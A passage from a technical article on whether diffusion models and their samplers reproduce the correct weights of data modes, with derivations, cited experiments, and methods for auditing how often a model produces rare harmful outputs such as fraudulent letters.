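$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\!\left[(v_p-v_q)\cdot\nabla_x\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right]=-\beta(t)\,F(p_t\,\|\,q_t).$$

Adding up the losses from clean data to the final level $T$ yields

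$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int_0^T\beta(t)\,F(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\,dt+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,q_T).$$

*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) uses a version of this result and credits it to A. J. Stam's 1959 work. The end term is small because both distributions are nearly pure noise at the highest noise level. The KL divergence is therefore almost entirely a weighted sum of Fisher divergences, so a wrong mode weight must raise the Fisher divergence at some noise levels.

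Numerical integration gives the following values for the mixture with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The last column is the KL divergence between the two noised distributions, so the drop from one row to the next is the contribution of the noise levels between those rows.

| Signal $\alpha$ | Peaks at | Fisher divergence | KL divergence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | ±5 | 0.00001 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | ±3.5 | 0.0038 | 0.831 |
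| 0.25 | ±2.5 | 0.059 | 0.815 |
| 0.1 | ±1.6 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 0.04 | ±1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | ±0.5 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | ±0.16 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 0.000045 | ±0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

The levels between $\alpha=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$ contribute 0.80 of the 0.83 nats. The less noisy levels, those with $\alpha$ above 0.25, contribute only 0.017 in total. Dennehy and colleagues use a linear schedule in their experiments, $\beta(t)=20t$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, which gives $\alpha_t=e^{-10t^2}$. On that schedule, $\alpha$ falls from 0.25 to 0.001 between $t=0.37$ and $t=0.83$.

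Moving the peaks further apart reduces the Fisher divergence on clean data, but it doesn't reduce the total across noise levels. It only shifts the contributions to heavier noise. Peaks at $\pm50$ overlap when $\alpha$ is a hundred times smaller than for peaks at $\pm5$. If the schedule stopped at $\alpha = 0.000045$, the end term would be nearly 0.08, almost a tenth of the total, and training would miss that part. The final level must therefore be noisy enough to merge the most distant modes.

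### What the sum says about a trained network

The identity compares two distributions that undergo the same noising. A neural network need not represent such a pair, because nothing forces the scores it learns at different levels to belong to one distribution. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved an inequality that covers this case. If $s_\theta(x,t)$ is the learned score, $\pi$ is the noise from which sampling starts and $p_\theta$ is the distribution of the samples, then

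$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\tfrac12\int_0^T\beta(t)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\|\nabla_x\log p_t(x)-s_\theta(x,t)\|^2\,dt+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,\pi).$$

The proof compares the distributions of whole paths under two processes. The true process runs from data to noise, and the learned one runs from noise to data. The KL divergence between these path distributions equals the right-hand side, and considering only the clean ends of the paths cannot increase it, which gives the inequality. Equality holds if the learned scores are those of some distribution as it diffuses into $\pi$.

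If the right-hand side of the bound is small, the mode weights of the samples are close to those of the data. Suppose it is 0.01 nats and the left peak holds 0.2 of the data. Sorting outputs into "left" and "right" cannot increase the KL divergence, so the left peak's share of the samples must lie between about 0.15 and 0.26. The bound applies to the random sampler run with infinitely small steps. A sampler that takes a few large steps adds its own error, and the deterministic sampler can produce a different distribution when the learned score is imperfect.

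Most diffusion training weights the levels by $1-\alpha_t$, as the loss of Ho, Jain and Abbeel also implies, rather than by $\beta(t)$. Song and colleagues found that switching to $\beta(t)$ consistently improved the likelihood that their models gave to images but slightly worsened their scores on a standard measure of image quality. For mode weights the choice matters little. On the linear schedule, the ratio of $\beta(t)$ to $1-\alpha_t$ rises only from about 10 to 17 across the productive levels, whereas at $t=0.01$ it is 200. The common weighting therefore gives relatively little emphasis to the cleanest levels, but these have the least information about the mode weights.

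The identity also shows how many examples the method needs, at least when the model is a family of distributions with a fixed number of parameters. With the right weighting, the denoising loss on a training sample, summed over the noise levels, equals the average negative log-likelihood minus a constant and an end term, so minimising it is almost the same as maximum likelihood. In *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025), Sinho Chewi and colleagues proved that the resulting estimates are asymptotically as precise as maximum likelihood estimates. *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that the proof needs essentially the same regularity conditions as classical maximum likelihood theory. The method therefore avoids the exponential penalty that Koehler, Heckett and Risteski found for score matching on clean data.

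Luo and Hashemi extended the result to a regression model with unknown component means and mixing weights. Their estimates reach the precision of maximum likelihood if the signal left at the final noise level goes to zero as the sample grows. They also showed that one fixed noise level is not enough, because at any such level the gradient that would correct the weights vanishes as the components move apart. Training at a range of levels removes the need to know beforehand how far apart the components are.

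These results concern models with a few parameters shared across all noise levels. A large network could fit the scores well at one level and badly at another, so the results don't guarantee it the same efficiency.

### A sensitivity index for mode weights

Dennehy and colleagues asked a narrower question: if the loss is small, how wrong can the weight be? They take two fixed components and let only the weight vary, with $\gamma^*$ for its true value. Their loss $\ell$ averages the squared difference in scores over the data and over all times $t$ from 0 to 1, with a weighting $\lambda_t$ and without the factor of one half:

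$$\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)=\int_0^1\lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t^{(\gamma^*)}}\big\|s_t^{(\gamma)}(x)-s_t^{(\gamma^*)}(x)\big\|^2dt.$$

The sensitivity index is the smallest ratio of this loss to the squared error in the weight:

$$L(\gamma^*)=\inf_{\gamma}\frac{\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2\le\frac{\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)}{L(\gamma^*)}.$$

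The inequality follows directly from the definition. A wrong weight must noticeably raise the loss if the index is large, but may barely change it if the index is near zero.

Their main example has two modes with variance 1 whose centres are 9 apart. Adding noise reduces the distance to $9\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the noise levels at which the modes overlap are easy to find. The table uses the linear schedule and equal true weights. Its last column gives, for a small error in the weight, the squared difference in scores at that noise level divided by the squared error.

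| Time $t$ | Signal $\alpha$ | Distance between modes | Part of each mode beyond the midpoint | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.0003% | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 7.4 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 5.7 | 0.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 2% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 2.6 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.027 | 1.5 | 23% | 1.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.0074 | 0.8 | 35% | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.0017 | 0.4 | 43% | 0.13 |
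| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.06 | 49% | 0.004 |

Nearly all of the sensitivity (94%) lies between $t=0.3$ and $t=0.75$. At lower noise levels the modes barely overlap, and at higher noise levels they overlap so much that the mixture is nearly the same whatever the weights.

Averaging the last column over time gives the index, but Dennehy and colleagues report two values for its minimum. A figure caption has 0.27, while the text has 0.37 and concludes that the squared error in the weight is at most about 2.7 times the loss. Recomputing the index at $\gamma^*=0.5$, where the caption locates the minimum, suggests that both are correct for different settings:

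| Schedule | Weighting $\lambda_t$ | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.37 |
| Linear | $1-\alpha_t$ | 0.34 |
| Cosine | $1-\alpha_t$ | 0.27 |

The first row matches the paper's text and the setting of its theorem. The last row matches the caption and the weighting used in its experiments. An index of 0.37 gives a multiplier of 2.7, so a loss of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.052 in the weight. An index of 0.27 gives a multiplier of 3.7, and the same loss allows an error of up to 0.061. The discrepancy does not affect the argument.

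Their theorem guarantees that the index is positive for two Gaussians with identity covariance, in any number of dimensions, under the schedule $\beta(t)=\beta_1t$ and with $\lambda_t=1$. It assumes that the model's weight lies between $a$ and $1-a$ for some $a$ between 0 and one half. With $\Delta$ for the distance between the means and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the ratio of the loss to the squared error always exceeds

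$$\frac{\big(1-\Phi(\Delta\sqrt{\alpha_1})\big)\big(\sqrt{k^2+16}-k\big)}{7\,\beta_1\,\gamma^*(1-\gamma^*)}\,e^{-(k^2+k)/4},\qquad k=\Big|\log\tfrac{1-a}{a}\Big|+\Big|\log\tfrac{1-\gamma^*}{\gamma^*}\Big|.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear because only a point's position along the line joining the two means shows which mode it came from.

The guarantee is loose. For modes 9 apart with equal weights, $\beta_1=20$ and a model weight between 0.1 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.0056, about 1/66 of the true index of 0.37. The guarantee is also much weaker for the very small weights that matter for rare behaviour.

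Applying the inequality to a real model raises two difficulties. It assumes that the model has exactly the right components and errs only in their weights. It also requires the loss $\ell$, but developers see the denoising loss during training, which equals $\ell$ plus a constant because the noise cannot be guessed perfectly. Dennehy and colleagues note that the denoising loss is therefore an upper bound on $\ell$, but it is usually far too high to be useful. For Gaussian modes with variance 1, the linear schedule and the common weighting, the constant is at least 0.28 per coordinate. Dividing 0.28 by an index of 0.34 gives a squared error of 0.8, which hardly restricts a number between 0 and 1. Only the excess over the lowest achievable loss is informative, and nobody knows that minimum exactly for real data.

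Computing the index requires the true weight and the true scores. For real data, Dennehy and colleagues replace the true scores with those of trained diffusion models. The index also depends on the noise schedule, and their experiments show that altering the schedule can distort the weights of the samples.

### Noise adds no information

The score of the noised data gives far more information about the mode weights than the score of the clean data does. This seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. Under that inequality, processing data without knowledge of an unknown quantity cannot create information about it, and adding noise is such a process.

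The first table above shows that the two facts are compatible. As $\alpha$ decreases from 1 to 0.25, the KL divergence falls slightly, from 0.832 to 0.815, because noised samples are a little less informative than clean ones. The Fisher divergence grows more than 5,000-fold. The clean samples therefore contain the information, but score matching on clean data makes almost no use of it.

Dennehy and colleagues formalise this by treating a learned score as a noisy observation of the true one, $\hat s_t=s_t+\sigma_tW$, where $W$ is Gaussian white noise. The KL divergence between the observations that two candidate weights would produce is the squared difference in scores divided by $2\sigma_t^2$, so it can be much larger at a middle noise level than on clean data. The data-processing inequality would rule this out if the middle-level observation could be produced from the clean one without using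 the weight, but they prove that it cannot. A diffusion network does not need to make this conversion, because it learns the score at each level from the training examples.

They also prove that, under conditions on how strongly the scores depend on the weight, an estimator with access to the middle noise level beats every estimator restricted to the clean score by at least a factor of two in worst-case squared error. As they acknowledge, nobody can verify the theorem's bounds by computation, so the index is the more practical of their two results.

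### Right samples with wrong densities

Some users of diffusion models want the probability of a given output as well as samples. One way to get it is to have the network output an energy $U_t(x)$, which is low where the density is high. The model's density at noise level $t$ is then proportional to $e^{-U_t(x)}$, and its score is $-\nabla_xU_t(x)$. The usual denoising loss can train such a network, but this loss depends only on the energy's gradient in $x$.

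OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, point out that energies learned this way can misstate the relative proportions of separate modes. The loss determines the proportions at middle noise levels, because the modes overlap there, but barely constrains them at low noise, for the same reason that score matching on clean data barely does. Nothing in the loss forces the proportions at the clean level to match the correct ones learned at the middle levels.

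A network can produce samples in nearly the right proportions even when its density at zero noise has the wrong weights. For the mixture with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose the network has the correct energy at every level noisier than $\alpha=0.5$ but has the weights reversed at every cleaner level. By the first table, the reversed levels add only about 0.0006 nats to the right-hand side of Song and colleagues' bound, and the end term adds another 0.0002. The share of samples in the left peak must then be within 0.02 of the correct 0.2. But the density computed directly from the energy at zero noise would put 0.8 in the left peak.

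The samples have the right mode weights because each one settles into a peak at noise levels where the score is right. The energy at zero noise uses none of those levels. Song and colleagues describe another way to compute a density, which follows the deterministic sampler from the output back to the starting noise and adds up how much the paths spread or converge on the way. This method uses the scores at all levels and gives the density of what the deterministic sampler produces, so the density and the samples agree. It is much slower because it runs the network many times for each output.

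Methods that reweight samples by their estimated probability become less accurate when the energies are wrong. In *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators*, Grenioux and Noble (2026) tested a group of these methods, which aim to correct a diffusion model's samples so that they match a known target distribution. Several worked well on mixtures of Gaussians when given exact densities and scores. When the diffusion models were trained from data instead, every method did much worse, which Grenioux and Noble attribute mainly to inaccurate log-densities.

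### Comparing levels with a classifier

The remedy proposed by OuYang and colleagues connects the noise levels to each other. They draw points from $N$ different levels and ask the model which level each point came from. The model has to answer with its own densities:

$$P_\theta(\text{level }i\mid y)=\frac{p^\theta_{t_i}(y)}{\sum_{j=1}^N p^\theta_{t_j}(y)}.$$

The added loss is the cross-entropy of these answers, the standard loss for classifiers.

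In the mixture with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the point $y=3$ is two standard deviations from the right peak both in the clean data, where that peak is at 5, and in the data at $\alpha=0.04$, where it is at 1. The left peak contributes almost nothing, so both densities at this point are about 0.043 and the correct probability is 50% for each noise level. A model with the correct weights at $\alpha=0.04$ but a weight of only 0.2 on the right peak in the clean data would give "clean" a probability of 20%. It would be wrong about many training points, which would raise the classification loss.

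The comparison works only if at least one of the levels is noisy enough for the modes to overlap. If the modes are separate at both levels and the weights are reversed at both, the error cancels in the ratio. OuYang and colleagues prove a related result for two levels that are very close together. The classification loss then reduces to matching the rate at which the log-density changes with the noise level. This rate is also insensitive to mode weights, because the log-density within one mode is the logarithm of the weight plus a term for the mode's shape, and the weight does not change with the noise level. They also show that penalties for violating the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under noise, have the same weakness, although earlier papers had claimed otherwise.

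The classification loss cannot replace the denoising loss, because many wrong models would also minimize it. Multiplying the densities at all noise levels by the same function of $y$ leaves every classification unchanged. The two losses together have a unique minimum at the true densities. The additional computation is modest, since comparing two levels takes one more evaluation of the network for each sampled noise level.

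OuYang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of 40 Gaussians. In the table below, sample error is the maximum mean discrepancy between generated and true samples, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Dimensions | Training | Classification loss | Sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Denoising only | 9.2 | 0.99 |
| 8 | With classification | 4.4 | 0.69 |
| 32 | Denoising only | 85 | 1.20 |
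| 32 | With classification | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 128 | Denoising only | 384 | 1.99 |
| 128 | With classification | 4.4 | 3.54 |

Ordinary diffusion training produced good samples in every case, but the densities it learned at different noise levels became increasingly inconsistent as the number of dimensions grew. The added loss corrected the densities, though the samples were somewhat worse in 128 dimensions.

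A method trained to reduce the classification loss will do well on that loss, so the other tests are more persuasive. In a 128-dimensional problem with known densities, only the models trained with the added loss agreed closely with the true log-densities at every noise level. When OuYang and colleagues combined two learned mixtures into one, the added loss also kept the proportions of the regions much closer to the correct ones. They also estimated the difference in free energy between a small molecule in a solvent and in a vacuum, which depends on the relative probability of distant states. Adding the classification loss to an existing method moved its estimate from 27.30 to 29.02, compared with a reference value of 29.43.

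All these experiments are small by the standards of image generation, and OuYang and colleagues leave large image models and text to future work. An auditor with an ordinary diffusion model should therefore estimate the probability of a harmful mode from samples, and not rely on an energy learned at zero noise unless someone has checked its mode weights separately.

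## Checking whether a sampler gives each mode its right share

A sampler can get the mode weights wrong even if the network has learned every score exactly. Developers can shift the weights by changing the number of steps, the noise schedule, whether the sampler adds fresh noise, or how strongly it pushes outputs to match a prompt.

### How an accurate network can produce wrong weights

The effect of the number of steps is easy to calculate for the two peaks at $\pm5$, because the exact score has a formula. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a widely used deterministic sampler, follows the probability flow in finite steps. At each step it uses the score to estimate the clean data point and the noise, then recombines them at the next, lower noise level. The table shows which starting points end up in the left peak when DDIM starts from pure noise and takes equal steps in $t$ on the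 linear schedule.

| Steps | Left peak's share if the data have 20% | Left peak's share if the data have 0.1% | Spread of each peak (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 0.018% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 18.4% | 0.052% | 0.83 |
| No limit | 20.6% | 0.112% | 1.00 |

With five steps, a peak that should hold 20% of the samples loses a fifth of its share, while a peak that should hold 0.1% loses more than four fifths. The long early steps move every point towards the average of the data, which for a rare mode is almost the centre of the common one. Many points that should have reached the rare peak therefore cross the dividing line. (Even with no limit on the steps the shares are slightly too high, because the noisiest level of the schedule still contains a trace of the data, which a start from pure noise lacks.)

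In this example an auditor might notice the error, because the peaks also come out too narrow. Dennehy and colleagues found that the weights can be wrong even when the shapes are right. They used a mixture of two Gaussians in ten dimensions, with a true weight of 0.6, and gave the sampler the exact score and 100 steps. They then altered the linear and cosine noise schedules so that the sampler took fewer steps at the noise levels where the score depends on the weight. For the modes 9 apart in the previous section, an even schedule takes 45 of its 100 steps in the sensitive range between $t=0.3$ and $t=0.75$, while one that crosses the range ten times faster takes four or five.

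As the sensitivity index fell, the mode weights estimated from the samples became more biased and more variable, but the means and covariances of the modes stayed accurate under every schedule. With infinitely small steps and an exact score, the schedule would make no difference, so the error comes from crossing the critical range in too few steps.

Their second experiment used a trained network and MNIST images of handwritten digits. They kept only the ones and eights, compressed each image to 12 numbers with an autoencoder, and trained diffusion models on mixtures of the two digits. The true weight was 0.4, and a separate classifier counted the digits in the generated images. With the ordinary linear schedule and 100 steps, the relative error in the weight was 1%. They then changed only the sampling schedule, using the same trained network. With a schedule whose sensitivity index was ten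 times smaller, the relative error was 31%, so the share was wrong by about 0.12.

Dennehy and colleagues describe the images from the two schedules as comparable in fidelity, but they base this on the images themselves and give no quality score. The 1% figure is also imprecise, because it corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the weight, which is as large as the standard error of a count from 15,000 samples. But an error of 0.12 is far too large to be due to chance in any sample of reasonable size.

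Dennehy and colleagues also computed the index for other properties of a ten-dimensional mixture. It was above 2 for the position of a mode and above 0.6 for its covariance, compared with 0.37 for the weight. The comparison is rough because these figures depend on the units chosen for each property, but it fits what they saw in the samples, which preserved the positions and shapes of the modes but not their weights.

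### Deterministic samplers, deeper networks and guidance

Deterministic and random samplers can give different results when the learned score is imperfect. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, trained networks on 20,000 images each from CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and CelebA (celebrity portraits), then generated images from the same networks with both kinds of sampler. The deterministic images looked good, but some were unusually similar to their neighbours, sharing a background colour, facial direction or gender. The random sampler's images and the training images did not cluster in this way.

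Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by counting how many other images lay within a fixed distance of each image. If a sampler concentrates its outputs, a few images have very many neighbours, and the distribution of these counts has a heavier tail than it does for the training data. They found heavier tails across a wide range of network sizes and training lengths.

They trace the problem to scores that the network learned badly at high noise. In their experiments, learning the low-noise scores made the same network's high-noise scores worse. This could distort mode weights, because the paths divide between distant modes while the noise is still fairly high. But the neighbour counts do not measure mode weights, since samples can bunch together inside a single mode while every mode keeps its correct share.

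Dennehy and colleagues also cite two studies of bias amplification, in which a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data. They cite Nathan Roos and colleagues (2026) as evidence that the choice of sampling algorithm matters, and Shahin Hakemi and colleagues' *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) as evidence that the network's architecture does too. An auditor who finds a wrong weight should therefore not assume that the sampler caused it.

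Guidance changes the weights in another way. It is a common technique for making an image match its prompt $c$ more closely, and it replaces the score with

$$s_{\text{guided}}(x,t)=s(x,t)+g\,\big(s(x,t\mid c)-s(x,t)\big),$$

where $g$ is a number that the developer chooses. At $g=1$ this is the ordinary score for that prompt. Above 1, the sampler overstates whatever distinguishes the prompt's images from images in general, so there is no reason for the mode weights to match those of the data, even with a perfect network and unlimited steps. A check with guidance switched off can show whether the network learned the weights, but it doesn't measure the weights that users get.

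### Checks that miss a wrong weight

The training loss depends only on the network, so it was the same for both sampling schedules in the MNIST experiment. The low-noise part of the loss also doesn't show when the network itself has learned the wrong mode weights.

Statisticians have developed tests that compare samples with a target distribution using only the target's score, and these might seem ideal for the purpose. The best known are Stein discrepancies. Let $p$ be the distribution of the samples and $q$ the distribution that they should follow. For any smooth vector-valued function $f$ that does not grow too fast,

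$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[s_q(x)\cdot f(x)+\nabla\cdot f(x)\big]=\int\nabla\cdot\big(q(x)f(x)\big)\,dx=0,$$

where $\nabla\cdot f$ adds up the derivative of each component of $f$ with respect to its own coordinate. If the samples come from a different distribution, the average of the same expression over the samples will be non-zero for some $f$. The Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a chosen set of functions $\mathcal F$:

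$$\mathrm{SD}(p\,\|\,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[s_q(x)\cdot f(x)+\nabla\cdot f(x)\big]\Big|.$$

Unfortunately, the Fisher divergence limits how large this can be. The first identity also holds with $p$ in place of $q$, and subtracting it cancels the term $\nabla\cdot f$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(s_q-s_p)\cdot f\big]\Big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\|s_q-s_p\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\|f\|^2}\le\sqrt{2F(p\,\|\,q)},$$

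provided that every function in $\mathcal F$ has a mean square of at most 1 under $p$. Wenliang and Kanagawa use this argument to show that Stein discrepancies miss wrong weights whenever the Fisher divergence does. Liu and colleagues treat the Fisher divergence as the extreme case in which $\mathcal F$ contains every suitable function of that size. The best choice of $f$ is then proportional to the difference between the scores.

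For peaks at $\pm5$ with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the limit is 0.0046. Random variation in an average over $n$ samples is typically around $1/\sqrt n$, so even with the best possible $f$, a test would need roughly 50,000 samples to detect a signal of that size. Counting the samples on each side of zero would reveal the error with about 20 samples. If a model writes fraudulent letters ten times too often, at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the limit is about 0.0017 and the test needs roughly 350,000 samples. A count of the first thousand samples would find about ten fraudulent letters instead of the expected one.

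In practice most people use the kernel Stein discrepancy. It builds the functions in $\mathcal F$ from a kernel $k(x,y)$, which is typically large when two points are close together. The largest average then has an explicit formula. For $n$ samples,

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k_q(x_i,x_j),$$

$$k_q(x,y)=s_q(x)\cdot s_q(y)\,k+s_q(x)\cdot\nabla_y k+s_q(y)\cdot\nabla_x k+\nabla_x\cdot\nabla_y k.$$

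Liu and colleagues give conditions under which this discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are equal. As with the Fisher divergence, this guarantee applies only when the value is exactly zero. They also report an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance in terms of a related discrepancy. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. But the constant in the bound grows with the time it takes for a random process such as Langevin sampling to stop depending on its starting point. That time is very long for well-separated modes, so the bound guarantees very little.

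Wenliang and Kanagawa tested the kernel version with two kinds of kernel and five widths of each. For well-separated peaks, the best $f$ was almost zero everywhere, whichever kernel they used. They also drew 2,000 samples from an equal mixture and compared them with models with other weights. The discrepancy depended too weakly on the weight to identify the right weight.

Wenliang and Kanagawa partly remedy this by broadening both distributions before comparing them. They add noise to the samples, raise the model's density to a power $\beta$ below 1, and choose the $\beta$ that makes the discrepancy smallest, so that differences due only to the added noise mostly cancel. They repeat this for many amounts of noise and keep the largest result. The new measure depended more strongly on the weight and varied less from sample to sample, and it gave similar results for mixtures with heavier tails.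 But it still could not reliably identify an equal mixture. It is also not a true measure of distance, because it can be positive for two identical distributions and zero for two Gaussians with different variances. Wenliang and Kanagawa therefore suggest using it after the ordinary test, to look for isolated modes.

These tests are also harder to use when auditing a diffusion model, because nobody knows the true score of real images. The network's own score at zero noise is the obvious substitute, but it contains less information about the mode weights than the network's score at any other noise level.

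Sample-quality scores have a different weakness. If a score averages ratings of individual images, equally good images of ones and eights give the same average in any proportion. The Fréchet inception distance, the usual score for image generators, compares whole sets of images by passing them through an image-recognition network and comparing the mean and covariance of the resulting features. A wrong weight changes both, but the change is small for a rare group. If fraudulent letters make up 1% of the outputs instead of 0.1%, the mean moves by only 0.9% of the distance between the two groups' means. The score alone also doesn't show whether a change comes from a wrong weight or from a slight blur in every image.

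### Counting the modes directly

In *Improving the Evaluation of Samplers on Multi-Modal Targets*, Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025) argue that anyone who proposes a new sampler should report its mode weights. They divide the space into regions $S_1,\dots,S_K$, one for each mode, and estimate each weight by the share of samples in its region. The result is easy to interpret and takes almost no compute once the samples exist. Researchers seldom report it, although a sampler can fail this test even when it has the locations of all the modes.

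One benchmark for samplers uses a mixture of two Gaussians with weights of two thirds and one third. It varies the number of dimensions and the distance between the modes, and each setting has 48 estimates of the larger weight, each from 8,192 samples. The samplers tested work from a known density, unlike a trained image generator. A form of Langevin sampling failed as soon as the barrier between the modes became substantial. Sequential Monte Carlo and replica exchange, which both pass through a series of easier distributions, did well until both the distance and the number of dimensions were large.

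A diffusion-based sampler performed best in high dimensions. Grenioux and colleagues suggest this is because adding noise preserves the mode weights at every intermediate level, whereas the other two methods use intermediate distributions that change them. They tuned all the samplers using correct samples, which users would not normally have, so the results show each method's best performance.

Consistent estimates can still be wrong. When Langevin sampling stayed trapped in the mode where it started, all 48 estimates were identical and wrong. With 8,192 independent samples, unbiased estimates of a weight of two thirds should differ by about half a percentage point. An auditor should be suspicious of repeated runs that agree much more closely than random sampling would produce.

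For a model trained on data, the auditor first has to define the regions. A classifier can do this by sorting outputs into groups such as "fraudulent" and "harmless", and the auditor should fix its threshold before counting. The auditor then applies the same classifier to samples from the model and to real examples held out of training. Using one classifier for both cancels some of its errors, but it may treat generated examples differently from real ones, so people should label a random part of each set by hand. The classifier's false alarms also distort a group's measured share more as the group becomes rarer.

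Both counts contain sampling error. If the shares are $\hat w_1$ in $n_1$ generated examples and $\hat w_2$ in $n_2$ real ones, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$\hat w_1-\hat w_2\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat w_1(1-\hat w_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat w_2(1-\hat w_2)}{n_2}}.$$

This works when each group contains at least a few dozen examples.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a company has trained a diffusion model to write letters and runs it with a deterministic sampler that takes 50 steps. An auditor classifies 20,000 held-out letters and 20,000 generated ones, then generates two more sets from the same model with slower samplers.

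| Source of the letters | Fraudulent, out of 20,000 | Share | Difference from held-out data, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 400 | 2.00% | – |
| Deterministic, 50 steps | 290 | 1.45% | −0.55 (−0.81 to −0.29) |
| Deterministic, 1,000 steps | 372 | 1.86% | −0.14 (−0.41 to 0.13) |
| Random, 1,000 steps | 392 | 1.96% | −0.04 (−0.31 to 0.23) |

The company's sampler produces too few fraudulent letters. Their share is between 16% and 38% too low in relative terms, which is unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 steps the difference is small enough to be chance, and the random sampler gives nearly the same result, so the main fault is in the 50-step setting, not the network. The test can't rule out smaller errors. With the slower deterministic sampler, the true share could still be a fifth below the share in the data.

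A deterministic sampler also allows a more precise comparison of step counts, because the auditor can start both runs from the same noise. If cutting the steps from 1,000 to 50 changes 100 letters from fraudulent to harmless and 18 from harmless to fraudulent, the net change is 82 letters, or 0.41 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.05. Two independent sets of letters would give a standard error of 0.13. The error is smaller with shared noise because letters that stay in the same group add no uncertainty to the difference.

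If the share keeps changing each time the auditor doubles the number of steps, the sampler still takes too few. If two different samplers agree with each other at very fine steps but not with the data, the network has probably learned the wrong weight, or the classifier treats generated letters differently from real ones. Labelling some letters by hand can show which. If the fast sampler matches the data but the slow one does not, two errors may be cancelling out, and the match may disappear when the company changes a setting.

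The lower rate of fraud at 50 steps doesn't show that the network has become less likely to write such letters. If the company later switched to a slower, higher-quality sampler, the rate would rise by about a quarter without any further training.

### Planting a mode of known weight

Held-out data give only an estimate of the true weight, which may be poor for a very rare group. A developer who can train the model can avoid this by adding a harmless, easily recognised group to the training data at a chosen rate. For example, 1 training letter in 1,000 could be an invitation to a fictitious chess tournament, with a name that appears nowhere else. The true weight is then exactly 0.001, and the developer can search for the name instead of using a classifier.

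The digit experiment by Dennehy and colleagues used the same idea on a small scale. They trained a separate model on each mixture, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.02, and kept the training procedure and number of examples the same. But that range contains no rare group, and the calculation at the start of this section shows that the same sampler can be nearly right about a weight of 0.2 and badly wrong about 0.001. A better test is to plant several groups, at rates such as 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%, and check whether the relative error grows as the rate falls.

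Planted groups should also resemble the harmful one in other ways. A very distinctive group merges with the rest of the data only at high noise, so it tests a different part of the schedule from a harmful group that closely resembles ordinary letters. Planting both distinctive groups and groups that differ from ordinary letters in only a few details covers more of the schedule. A correct share for every planted group is still only indirect evidence about fraud, because an invented chess tournament may be easier for the network to learn than the many forms a fraudulent letter can take.

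## Why a small training error still allows a wrong rare rate

Even a training loss that responds to mode weights may respond too weakly to reveal a wrong rare rate. Suppose 1 letter in 100,000 in the training data is fraudulent, and the trained model writes such letters 1 time in 10,000. The additive error, the difference between the two rates, is 0.00009. The relative error, that difference divided by the true rate, is 900%. Accurately predicting how many fraudulent letters the model will write in a year requires a small relative error, but training losses and most theoretical guarantees limit the additive error.

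If the model gets everything else right, the total variation is also 0.00009. For the KL divergence, write $\varepsilon$ for the true rate and $r\varepsilon$ for the model's. When both are small,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\varepsilon\,(r-1-\ln r).$$

A rate ten times too high gives $6.7\times10^{-5}$ nats, and one ten times too low gives $1.4\times10^{-5}$. The bracket depends only on the relative error, so the same tenfold mistake gives a hundredth as many nats when the behaviour is a hundred times rarer.

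An error in the rate of fraud this small raises the training loss by a practically undetectable amount. For 500-token letters with an average loss of 2 nats per token, correcting the rate would lower that average by 0.00000013 nats. A tiny improvement in the wording of ordinary letters would lower it just as much. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss precisely enough to detect such a small gap.

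Comparing two models on the same held-out letters cancels the unknown minimum. Suppose one model has the correct rate, the other has the tenfold error, and they agree on everything else. The correct model does better by 0.00009 nats on each harmless letter and worse by 2.3 nats on each fraudulent one. A reliable comparison needs tens of thousands of letters, about as many as counting the fraudulent ones would need. Two real models would also differ in many other ways, and the effects of those differences would be large enough to hide this one.

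### What the guarantees for diffusion models allow

The table shows which model rates are compatible with a given guarantee, first for a mode that contains a fifth of the data and then for the fraudulent letters.

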